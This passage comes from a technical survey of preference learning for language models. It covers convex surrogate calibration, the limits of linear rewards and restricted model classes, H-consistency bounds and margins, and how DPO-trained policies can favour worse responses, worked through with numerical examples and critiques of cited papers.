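where r is strictly convex and grows faster than any linear function. Its minimizer ranks responses by net wins, meaning the total weight of their victories minus that of their defeats. Duchi and colleagues prove that, when the majorities have no cycle, this gives the right order exactly when the better response in every pair also has more net wins. The low-noise condition guarantees this, so the loss orders the three responses in the previous table correctly. But in the 51/51/99 example, 2 has far more net wins than 1, and the linear loss makes the same mistake as the logistic loss.

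### Convex losses on a whole list of scores

A surrogate can be any convex function of all the scores for a prompt, not just a sum over pairs. Duchi and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that even this wider choice of surrogates might not help. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) reports that Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in 2012 that no convex surrogate on one score per item is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, the target loss of Duchi and colleagues. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

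A cycle gives a short proof for surrogates that treat all responses alike. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, with all pairs equally common. If a set of scores minimizes the surrogate risk, rotating it so that B gets A's score, C gets B's and A gets C's gives the same risk, as does a second rotation. Because the risk is convex, the average of the three sets also minimizes it, and that average gives every response the same score. A total tie has a misranking risk of 50%, while the order A, B, C has a risk of 46.7%. The surrogate therefore has a minimizer that does not minimize misranking risk.

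Calauzènes and colleagues proved the same for two measures of search quality, mean average precision and expected reciprocal rank. Mean average precision is high when all the relevant results are near the top of the list. Expected reciprocal rank is based on a model of a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory result, and it is higher when the user is likely to stop earlier.

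Other ranking measures, such as normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), do have convex calibrated surrogates. NDCG adds up the relevance of the results, with smaller weights further down the list. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* shows that the best order under NDCG sorts results by one average per result. The squared loss for predicting this average is convex, and minimizing it gives the right order.

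Expected reciprocal rank is just as easy if each result satisfies the user independently of the others, because the best list then sorts results by their chance of satisfying a user. This rule can fail when results are dependent. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied by either A or B, and the other 40% only by C. Sorting by individual chances gives A, B, C, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73. The list A, C, B scores 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80, because B satisfies only users whom A has already satisfied.

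### More outputs than responses

The results on lists of scores do not show what a convex surrogate could do with more outputs. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest number of real outputs for which some convex surrogate is calibrated. They allow any rule for turning the outputs into a prediction, not only sorting. Some losses need only one output, while others need almost as many as there are possible labels.

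For pairwise disagreement and mean average precision, the number of outputs a convex surrogate needs provably grows at least in proportion to r², where r is the number of items. A model with one score per response has only r outputs, so for large r it can't succeed with any convex loss, whatever the decoding rule.

One output per pair is enough for pairwise disagreement. If a model predicts the log-odds for each pair separately, the logistic loss recovers every η, and the η values determine the expected disagreement of any order. This takes r(r − 1)/2 outputs, or 120 for 16 responses, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

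However, the developer must still turn the pairwise predictions into an order, and finding the order with the lowest expected disagreement is the feedback arc set problem again. The extra outputs make the convex loss calibrated, but they move the hard step from training to decoding. If the majorities have no cycle, decoding is easy, so a pairwise model would get the 51/51/99 example right. A developer who only needs to know which of two responses is better doesn't have to decode.

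### Linear rewards and unanimous preferences

Restricting the scores can produce errors that an unrestricted score model would not make. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features, r(y) = θ · x(y). This resembles a reward model that trains only its last layer. Each annotator ranks all the responses by their own weight vector. The training loss sums a convex penalty over all annotators and all pairs, so every pair appears equally often.

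They judge the resulting order by two axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers a to b, then a ranks above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, and some linear reward produces it, then that is the order the method returns.

Their main theorem covers every convex loss that somewhere falls below its value at zero and is either strictly convex or never decreases as an annotator's less preferred response gains on the preferred one. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. Every loss the theorem covers violates both axioms for some choice of features and annotators.

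The proof builds six responses from three close pairs. With particular numbers filled in, the features are as follows.

| Response | Features | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1.15 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 1.09 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.61 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.56 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.05 |

Suppose 70% of annotators have weights (1, 3), which give the order a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other 30% have weights (−1, 0), which give c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Every annotator prefers c′ to c, but minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of about (0.53, 0.08), which score c above c′. The majority's weights would satisfy both axioms.

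Minimising the loss gives other weights because the loss depends on the sizes of majorities as well as their directions. Seventy percent of annotators prefer a to b, and the same share prefer b to c, so the fit is best when the two score gaps are similar, which requires a second weight near zero. But c′ ranks above c only if the second weight is more than twice the first. Since c and c′ have almost the same features, changing the weights hardly affects the loss on that pair, so its unanimous vote has little influence on the weights.

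With unrestricted scores, the logistic loss would rank everything in this example correctly, because average win rates give the order a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. Ge and colleagues note an earlier result that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality when rewards are unrestricted. The violation therefore comes from combining the loss with linear rewards.

Failure is possible even without a convex surrogate. The Kemeny rule minimizes misranking risk directly by picking the order that has the fewest disagreements with annotators over all pairs. Ge and colleagues show that this rule can also violate Pareto optimality if it may choose only among orders that a linear reward can produce. A developer limited to linear rewards could therefore reverse a unanimous preference, even with unlimited computing power and no surrogate.

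They then try a loss that counts only majorities, much like the combined judgments in the 2013 paper. This approach satisfies majority consistency for every loss function that never decreases in this sense and falls below its value at zero. But they prove that with linear rewards, any method that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality for some annotators.

The rule they propose, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both axioms. It gives each response a point for every other response that it beats by a majority. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each position the response with the most points among those that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. A linear program checks each candidate, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

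The method needs the majority preference on every pair and a list of all unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting a weight vector to each annotator and inferring a full ranking from it. They present their results as a way of comparing methods and don't claim better performance in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a more practical algorithm for linear rewards, which also accepts partial preferences and cycles. It reports that the algorithm produces fewer violations of both axioms than a linear Bradley–Terry model does.

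### Annotators with preferences of different strength

When annotators differ, recovering the majority order can be a poor goal. Suppose each annotator gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where β sets how consistently people choose. Let β = 10, and suppose 10% of annotators give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, while the other 90% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.03.

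Response A has an average utility of 0.100 and B has 0.027, but B wins 51.7% of comparisons, so every calibrated loss ranks B first. A developer who always returns A gives annotators 3.7 times as much utility on average as one who always returns B. Social choice theorists call the largest such ratio over all possible cases a method's distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study distortion in preference training when annotators differ.

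Two responses are enough to show how the ratio grows. If the majority's utility for B falls until B only just wins, the ratio in this example rises to almost 5. For large β, the same construction gives a ratio close to β/2. Each person in the minority counts for at most one full vote, however strong their preference, while people who barely care still tilt their votes slightly towards B. A larger β makes these slight preferences more visible in the votes.

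The logistic loss identifies the majority on this pair correctly, so convexity doesn't cause this loss of utility. As in the synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled comparisons don't show how strongly each annotator feels, so changing the loss function can't help. Ratings or repeated comparisons by the same person might supply that information.

### What remains under a common link

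If the same unknown increasing link applies to all pairs, the majorities can't form a cycle and strong transitivity holds. This rules out most of the examples above.

| Result | What the failure relies on | Can it occur under a common link? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly convex losses miss the order in cases like 51/51/99 | Majorities that violate strong transitivity | No |
| Minimizing misranking is NP-hard | Cycles | No |
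| Convex pairwise losses fail on three low-noise responses | Uneven sampling and violations of strong transitivity | No |
| No convex surrogate on scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement | A guarantee for all preferences, including cycles | No, with independent sampling |
| Convex losses with linear rewards reverse a unanimous pair | Linear rewards and two groups of annotators | Not in this example |
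| The majority's choice has a much lower average utility | Annotators with preferences of different strength | Yes, because any single pair fits a common link |
| A wrong link reverses two of four responses | Uneven sampling | Yes |

The impossibility theorems for convex surrogates apply when one loss must work for every possible set of preferences. They don't contradict the earlier result that smooth, strictly convex losses recover the order under any common link, provided scores are unrestricted and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

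Uneven sampling can still produce the wrong order, as the four-response chain shows, but only with four or more responses. With three, a smooth, strictly convex, calibrated loss gives the right order under a common link however often annotators see each pair. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3, but the loss scores 3 at least as high as 2. Then s₂ − s₃ is below the best prediction for that pair alone. The pulls from the three pairs must balance at the minimum, so s₁ − s₂ is also below its best prediction and s₁ − s₃ is above its own. Since s₁ − s₃ is no larger than s₁ − s₂, the best prediction for 1 over 3 must be smaller than that for 1 over 2, which contradicts strong transitivity. Similar arguments rule out the other reversals.

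The theorem on linear rewards is harder to set aside. Its counterexample for the logistic loss mixes two groups whose pooled preferences violate strong transitivity, because a beats c in 70% of comparisons while c′, which is worse than a, beats c in all of them. A common link rules out this example, but a restricted model may still have to get the sign wrong on one pair to fit the others more closely.

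## Restricted model classes and the case for margins

The calibration results apply to unrestricted predictors, whereas real reward models and policies have a fixed number of parameters.

### When linear scores keep the right direction

Suppose quality is linear in a list of response features, r(y) = θ · v(y), and let z = v(y) − v(y') be the difference in features for a pair. Annotators choose y over y' with probability F(θ · z), where F is unknown. The developer fits scores b · v(y) with a convex loss such as the logistic loss. The scores have the right order whenever b is a positive multiple of θ.

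Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that regression with a wrong link can still find θ up to a multiplicative constant. They let the true link be arbitrary, as long as the outcome depends on the features only through one linear combination. Their result needs three conditions:

- The loss is convex in the prediction.
- The expected loss has a proper minimizer. For preferences, this fails if some linear score agrees with every annotator, because larger weights then always reduce the logistic loss.
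- For every weight vector b, the average of b · z among pairs with the same true gap θ · z is a linear function of that gap.

For preference data, some multiple of θ always does at least as well as any given weights b. Among pairs with the same true gap t, the average of b · z is linear in t. Swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both b · z and t, so this average has no constant term and equals ct for some c. Annotators' choices depend on the pair only through t, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing each prediction with the average for its t can't raise the expected convex loss. Predicting ct is the same as using the weights cθ. With an increasing link and a calibrated loss, the best multiple is positive, because the slope of the expected loss at c = 0 is φ'(0), which is negative, times the average of (2F(t) − 1)t, which is positive.

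Elliptically symmetric features, such as jointly normal ones, satisfy the third condition for every θ, which matters because the developer doesn't know θ. If the features of a prompt's responses are independent draws from one such distribution, their differences are elliptically symmetric too. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave a related result for models of choice among several options, but conceded that its assumption was too restrictive for general use. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, notes that misspecification usually makes the estimators in such models inconsistent.

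Response features can easily violate the condition. Suppose a prompt has four common responses with features (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3). Quality is the sum of the two features, annotators follow a probit link, and all six pairs are equally common. On pairs with true gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the difference in the first feature is 1, −1, 0 and 1, which is far from linear in the gap. Minimizing the logistic loss gives weights of 1.69 and 1.89 instead of equal weights. A rare response with features (3.3, 0) then scores 5.57, while (0, 3) scores 5.68, although the rare response has higher quality and would win 62% of direct comparisons between the two.

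This error requires both the wrong link and the restriction to linear scores. A probit loss would make the weights equal, and the logistic loss would order the two responses correctly if the scores were unrestricted and the sampling were independent.

Pooling prompts can also break the condition, because the spread of the features may differ between prompts even if the features are elliptically symmetric for each one. Large quality gaps then come mostly from prompts with varied responses, so the relation between a feature and the gap can change with the size of the gap. The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it suits a reward model that trains only its last layer better than one that trains the whole network. Finally, it requires preferences to depend on a single linear combination of the features, which excludes the mixture of two groups that Ge and colleagues used to make linear rewards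 reverse a unanimous preference.

### H-consistency and minimizability gaps

Calibration does not in general guarantee consistency for restricted classes. After other researchers found a counterexample, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) published a corrigendum to their paper on adversarially robust classification, withdrawing an earlier claim that calibration always implies consistency.

H-consistency replaces the comparison with the best possible predictor by a comparison within the class. Let H be the set of scoring functions that a model can represent. Write R(h) for the misranking risk of a function h in H, R\*(H) for the lowest misranking risk in H, and R_φ(h) and R_φ\*(H) for the same quantities under a surrogate loss φ. An H-consistency bound has the form

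R(h) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R_φ\*(H) + M_φ(H)),

where Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The terms M(H) and M_φ(H) are minimizability gaps. To calculate one, find the lowest risk that any function in H reaches on each pair separately, average over pairs, and subtract the result from the lowest average risk that a single function reaches on all pairs together.

In the cycle of 60% majorities among A, B and C, for example, scores fitted to each pair separately can reach a logistic loss of 0.673 and an error rate of 40%. When one set of scores must fit all three pairs, the lowest logistic loss is 0.693, from equal scores, and the lowest error rate is 46.7%. The gaps are 0.020 for the logistic loss and 6.7 percentage points for the error rate.

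Mohri and Zhong (2026) apply this framework to preference training in *Mind the Gap*. Their claim that both gaps vanish when H contains all measurable functions is true for functions of a pair, but the cycle shows that it is false for score differences. They also prove that the logistic gap is zero if Bradley–Terry holds and the true quality function is in H.

A nonzero gap weakens the guarantee even at the exact minimum of the surrogate. In the cycle, the square-root bound for the logistic loss gives √(2 × 0.020) ≈ 0.20. Subtracting the misranking gap leaves an upper bound of 13 percentage points on the excess misranking over the best order. The actual excess, with all three responses tied, is 3.3 points.

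### A bound that fails on one pair

Mohri and Zhong's main negative result concerns classes with three properties:

- For any pair, some function in H ranks it either way.
- H contains the function that scores every response zero.
- For every ε > 0, there are two different responses to some prompt whose scores no function in H can separate by ε or more. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the usual definition, and they have near-synonymous responses in mind.

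For such a class, they prove that if an H-consistency bound holds for every function and every distribution, and Γ is continuous at zero, then Γ is at least 1 everywhere. The bound then guarantees only that the excess misranking risk is at most 100%.

The proof uses a distribution with a single pair of responses, y and y', whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. Every annotator prefers y'. Some function in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest misranking risk is zero. With only one pair, both minimizability gaps are also zero. The zero function ties the two responses, and under Mohri and Zhong's convention a tie counts as ranking y higher, so its misranking risk is 1. Its surrogate loss is φ(0), and no function in H has a loss below φ(ε). Its excess surrogate risk is therefore at most φ(0) − φ(ε), which goes to zero as ε does.

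For the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, this excess is only 0.005. The tie convention isn't essential, because a function that ranks the pair the wrong way has an excess logistic loss of at most 2ε and still errs every time. An unrestricted predictor with the wrong sign on a unanimous pair would have an excess loss of at least 0.693, because it could have brought the loss down to zero.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a uniform bound over all distributions and doesn't show that DPO misranks on any particular one. In the proof's example, the function that minimizes the logistic loss ranks the pair correctly, because the loss is lowest when the separation in the right direction is largest. An error arises only if training stops within 0.005 of the minimum instead of reaching it. If such pairs make up 2% of comparisons, they can add at most two percentage points to the misranking risk.

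In the lay summary of *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong describe a model that seems perfect on the surrogate but still ranks responses incorrectly. The theorem supports this only when the surrogate loss is measured as the excess over the best function in H. The logistic loss itself is at least log 2 (about 0.693) on every misranked pair, so the misranking risk can't exceed the average loss divided by log 2. A model with an average loss of 0.01 misranks at most about 1.4% of comparisons. In the one-pair example, the loss stays near 0.69 for every function in H.

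The theorem also doesn't cover every neural network. If a reward model's final layer can have weights of any size, the model can multiply all its scores by any positive number. Any pair that it can separate at all, it can then separate by any amount, which contradicts equicontinuity. On each pair, such a class can get as close to the lowest logistic loss as an unrestricted predictor can. The square-root bound therefore applies:

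R(h) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ √2 · √(R_log(h) − R_log\*(H) + M_log(H)).

This class enforces no minimum separation, so a margin isn't always necessary for an H-consistency bound. The negative result is relevant when something limits the size of score differences, such as weight decay, bounded outputs or a short training run.

### Hard and soft margins

Mohri and Zhong first restore a useful bound by requiring every function in H to separate every pair by at least γ, and assuming that H contains functions that separate each pair by exactly γ in either direction. Take a pair with η > 1/2. A function with the wrong sign is wrong by at least γ, so its conditional risk is at least ηφ(−γ) + (1 − η)φ(γ). A function that is right by γ has a conditional risk of ηφ(γ) + (1 − η)φ(−γ). The difference is (2η − 1)(φ(−γ) − φ(γ)), and the wrong sign adds 2η − 1 to the misranking risk, so Γ(t) = t/(φ(−γ) − φ(γ)).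 For DPO's loss, log(1 + e^(−βu)), this gives Γ(t) = t/(βγ).

With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the coefficient is 10, so if the minimizability gaps are zero, an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees an excess misranking risk of at most one percentage point. The guarantee is linear instead of a square root because functions in this class can't make small errors.

But ordinary networks can't meet the condition. If y is better than y' for one prompt and worse for another, and inputs vary continuously between the two, a continuous score difference must pass through zero, as Mohri and Zhong point out. The hard margin suits models that rank responses in the same order for every prompt, or models with jumps, such as decision trees and networks with quantized outputs.

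They also give an exception for finite domains, since text consists of sequences over a finite vocabulary. If the comparison distribution covers finitely many pairs, annotators agree on every pair, and the model can rank all pairs correctly, then scaling up its logits makes every margin as large as desired. The DPO loss then approaches zero, and so does the misranking risk. This case excludes noisy preferences, which are the reason for having a link function.

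For other cases, Mohri and Zhong move the margin from the class into the loss. If u is the score difference in favor of the chosen response, the margin-shifted loss is φ(u − γ). A model then pays more for a correct but small difference. Their bound multiplies the excess shifted loss by 1/φ(−γ) and adds a margin approximation gap:

A_γ(H) = average of [lowest shifted conditional risk in H / φ(−γ) − lowest misranking conditional risk in H].

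Most terms in the full bound cancel, and what remains is

R(h) ≤ (average shifted loss of h) / φ(−γ).

This inequality holds because the shifted loss is at least φ(−γ) on every misranked pair. It also holds with γ = 0, so it doesn't show that a margin is needed.

It also fails to establish consistency when annotators disagree. For the hinge loss, the shifted loss is max(0, 1 + γ − u). With an unrestricted predictor and a pair with η = 0.7, its conditional risk is (1 + γ) − 0.4u for u between −(1 + γ) and 1 + γ. The minimum is 0.6(1 + γ), at u = 1 + γ. Dividing by φ(−γ) = 1 + γ gives 0.6. The best possible error rate on this pair is 0.3, so the margin approximation gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for every margin γ.

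The same calculation for other losses gives the following upper bounds on the error rate. The predictor is unrestricted and minimizes each shifted loss exactly, so its true error rate is 0.30 in every cell. A predictor that always chose the wrong response would have an error rate of 0.70.

| Loss | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared hinge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
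| Cubic hinge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Logistic | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

If every majority were 70%, the hinge bound would still allow wrong signs on three-quarters of pairs. Most of the other entries exceed 0.70 and rule out nothing. Yet all these losses are calibrated, so Bartlett and colleagues' theorem guarantees the right sign at the minimum. For the three hinge losses, the margin only rescales u and the loss, because 1 + γ − u equals (1 + γ)(1 − u/(1 + γ)).

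The shift also does not remove the one-pair counterexample, because the shifted loss is still a continuous, non-increasing function of the score difference and the same proof applies. With γ = 1 and a largest separation of 0.01, the margin approximation gap for the logistic loss is 0.994, and the new bound is as uninformative as the old one.

Convex losses can fail when the margin is part of the target. Bao and colleagues study a target that counts a prediction as correct only if it has the right sign and a magnitude greater than γ. They prove that no convex loss is calibrated for this target among linear models, because convex losses favor predictions near zero when the two labels are almost equally likely. Convex losses can be calibrated if the more likely label's probability always exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount, but developers can't assume this about responses that are close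 in quality.

### Loss tails and structure-aware margins

Mohri and Zhong use the shifted bound to compare losses for models whose score differences can't exceed some capacity K. If annotators are unanimous and the model separates every pair correctly by K, the bound equals φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ), which they call the margin-capacity profile. For the loss max(0, 1 − u)^k with γ > K, the profile is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. With K = 2 and γ = 4, the profile is 0.60 for the hinge loss, 0.36 for the squared hinge, 0.22 for the cubic hinge and 0.53 for the logistic loss. They conclude that losses rising more steeply for badly misranked pairs have better guarantees for models of limited capacity.

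This ranking is based on upper bounds, and the true misranking risk in the example is zero for all four losses. The bounds also get worse as the margin grows. For the logistic loss with K = 2, the profile rises from 0.18 at γ = 0 to 0.53 at γ = 4. With 70% majorities and an unrestricted predictor, the three hinge losses rank in the opposite order, as the table above shows.

A fixed margin also demands the same separation between near-synonyms as between very different responses. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), which minimizes

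−log σ(βρ − τΔ(y, y')),

where ρ is again the difference of log-ratios, Δ is a distance between the two responses, and τ sets the scale. The distance can come from text embeddings, from the number of edits that turn one response into the other, or from the gap in scores under another reward model.

On a single pair, SA-DPO still gives the right sign, but its implied link depends on the distance between the responses. This can reverse an order that DPO gets right. Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly and compare only three pairs: A is above C by 1, C is above D by 1, and B is above D by 1.9. DPO puts A above D by 2 and B above D by 1.9, so it correctly ranks A above B. If A, C and D are near-synonyms with a margin close to zero, while B differs from D enough to get a margin of 1, SA-DPO puts B above D by 2.76 and therefore above A. The earlier proof for independently drawn responses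 doesn't cover SA-DPO, because it assumes the same loss on every pair.

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed margin and no reference model. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small number of added weights. They chose a SimPO margin of 0.7 by grid search and scaled SA-DPO's margins, which depend on embedding distance, to have the same average. They split test pairs into distinct and ambiguous ones at the median distance. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

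| Model, data and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO scored highest in every row, usually one or two points above SimPO. The Qwen model trained with SA-DPO also won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, judged these comparisons on only 200 prompts, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 65%. Mohri and Zhong report no head-to-head result against SimPO, so the gain over DPO in generated text could come from having any margin at all.

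Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO's loss stalled at 0.170 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the lower loss to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for synonyms, but something else in the training set-up probably caused it. Standard DPO has no margin to relax, and for the same scores and β, SA-DPO's loss is never lower than DPO's. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms further, by about 6.3 compared with 1.7 for DPO.

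In the other experiment, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with a margin of 1, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. This matches the predicted order. But annotators disagree on many such comparisons, so 99.7% probably means the model memorized individual labels.

These results are a reason to try adaptive margins, but they don't test the theory of H-consistency. None of the experiments varied the annotators' link function or measured how far a model was from the best one in its class.

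### A limited policy class under the right link

A restricted class can cause a reversal even when annotators follow the logistic link exactly and data are unlimited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes this case for DPO. The log-ratios of a policy with d parameters can represent only a d-dimensional surface of rewards, within a space that has one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. DPO picks the point on this surface closest to the true preferences in average KL divergence. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise the result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

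Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with qualities 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy has one parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ) for A, e^θ for B and 1 for C. Raising B above C therefore pushes A below C. With β = 1, they obtained the following policies.

| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | Method | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average quality |
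|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | DPO | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | AuxDPO | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | DPO | 0.48, 0.21, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | AuxDPO | 0.51, 0.19, 0.30 | 1.20 |

When B–C comparisons dominate, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and average quality falls below the reference policy's. IPO also reverses the order, with an average quality of 0.97.

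The failure here comes from the policy class together with the choice of pairs, not from the surrogate loss. No policy in the class ranks all three responses correctly. With the uneven comparisons, a positive θ adds 10 percentage points to the misranking risk and a negative θ adds 39, so minimizing misranking directly would also put B first. If both responses came independently from the uniform reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would put A first.

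This holds more generally when quality gaps are small. The KL divergence on a pair is then about one-eighth of the squared error in the predicted gap. For independent draws from the reference policy, the average squared error is twice the variance of the reward error under that policy. Two-stage training, which fits an accurate reward model and then optimizes the policy against it with a large KL penalty, minimizes the same variance to first order. DPO and two-stage training therefore find nearly the same policy, even if the model class can't represent the true reward.

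Gopalan and colleagues correct DPO for uneven comparisons using the local geometry of two-stage training. Near the reference policy, the surface of implied rewards is almost flat, and two-stage training depends on only part of the true reward. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B doesn't change the best θ, because θ raises one as it lowers the other. The true reward for A, B and C, (2, 1, 0), is the sum of (0.5, −0.5, 0), which a policy with θ = −0.5 implies, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which has no effect on the best θ.

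Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response an auxiliary variable that absorbs the part of the reward with no effect on the two-stage solution. It adds the difference between two responses' variables to DPO's predicted difference and constrains the variables so that they can't change that solution. Together, the policy and auxiliary variables can represent any reward, so the frequency of pairs no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the two-stage solution when β is large, but the approximation can be rough for smaller β. At β = 1, the best θ in the example is about −1, with an average quality of 1.42, but AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5.

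They tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were RewardBench v2, which contains preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, which contains exam questions. In one setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest, and in the other they trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO improved pairwise accuracy more than DPO did in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and setting, although IPO did better than both in one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also measured how often its generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct.

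| Training data | Base model | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

It is unclear whether the theory explains these gains. A model with billions of parameters has far more of them than a dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are usually linearly independent. The exact constraint then forces every auxiliary variable to zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keep the variables away from zero. Their theorem doesn't cover this version, which also reserved about three times as much GPU memory as DPO.

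The AuxDPO tests with fewer trainable parameters are more relevant to the theory, because a limited policy class should matter most there. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when training was restricted to the last transformer block or a small adapter inside it.

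## What a correct order does and does not give the trained policy

Even when the sign of every pair is right, the trained policy can produce the worse of two responses more often than the better one. A policy that ranks all responses correctly can still give them the wrong probabilities.

### Gains relative to the reference policy

Contextual preference accuracy counts correct signs. For DPO, a correct sign shows only that the ratio of the preferred response y's probability to that of the other response y' is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The trained policy may still give y a lower probability than y' and, as Wills and colleagues note, both responses may have become less likely.

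For the first case, suppose the reference policy gives y a probability of 10%, y' 40% and all other responses 50%. If 70% of annotators prefer y and β = 1, the DPO loss on this pair is lowest when the trained policy multiplies the odds of y against y' by 2.33, from 0.25 to 0.58. If the other responses keep their 50%, y ends up at 18.4% and y' at 31.6%, so the policy still produces the worse response more often even though it minimizes the loss.

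For the second case, suppose the reference policy gives y 30%, y' 30% and a third response z 40%. A policy that gives them 42%, 18% and 40% multiplies the odds of y against y' by 2.33. So does a policy that gives them 14%, 6% and 80%, which cuts the probabilities of both y and y' by more than half. If annotators only compare y with y', the two policies have the same DPO loss.

The first case isn't peculiar to DPO. For any pair, the KL-regularized policy satisfies

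log(π(y|x)/π(y'|x)) = log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) + (r(x, y) − r(x, y'))/β.

The trained policy therefore still favors y' whenever the reference policy's log-odds against y exceed the quality gap divided by β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that DPO and two-stage training pursue the same objective only if this never happens in the data. This conclusion is too strong, because the equation holds for every reference policy that gives both responses some probability. With Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited comparisons of every pair and an unrestricted policy class, DPO finds the same policy as two-stage training, and both favor the worse response on the same pairs. The paper's proposed method, Constrained Preference Optimization, changes the target by adding a constraint that favors policies under which the preferred response is more likely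 than the other.

### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measures how often policies meet this stricter standard. Its metric, ranking accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on samples of 1,000 examples from each of several common datasets.

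They also calculated an idealized accuracy, which a policy would reach if it perfectly minimized the DPO loss on the true preference probabilities. The table gives their results on the AlpacaFarm validation data, with the idealized figures shown as medians over a range of β. They repeated the measurement with log-probabilities divided by length because long responses have low total probabilities.

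| Model | Accuracy, by length | Idealized, by length | Accuracy, whole response | Idealized, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The idealized figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues estimated each preference probability from the share of raters who chose a response, and replaced unanimous shares with a value just below 1. When there are few raters, these shares tend to exaggerate majorities. The models may also have trained on quite different data, so part of the gap could come from poor generalization. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

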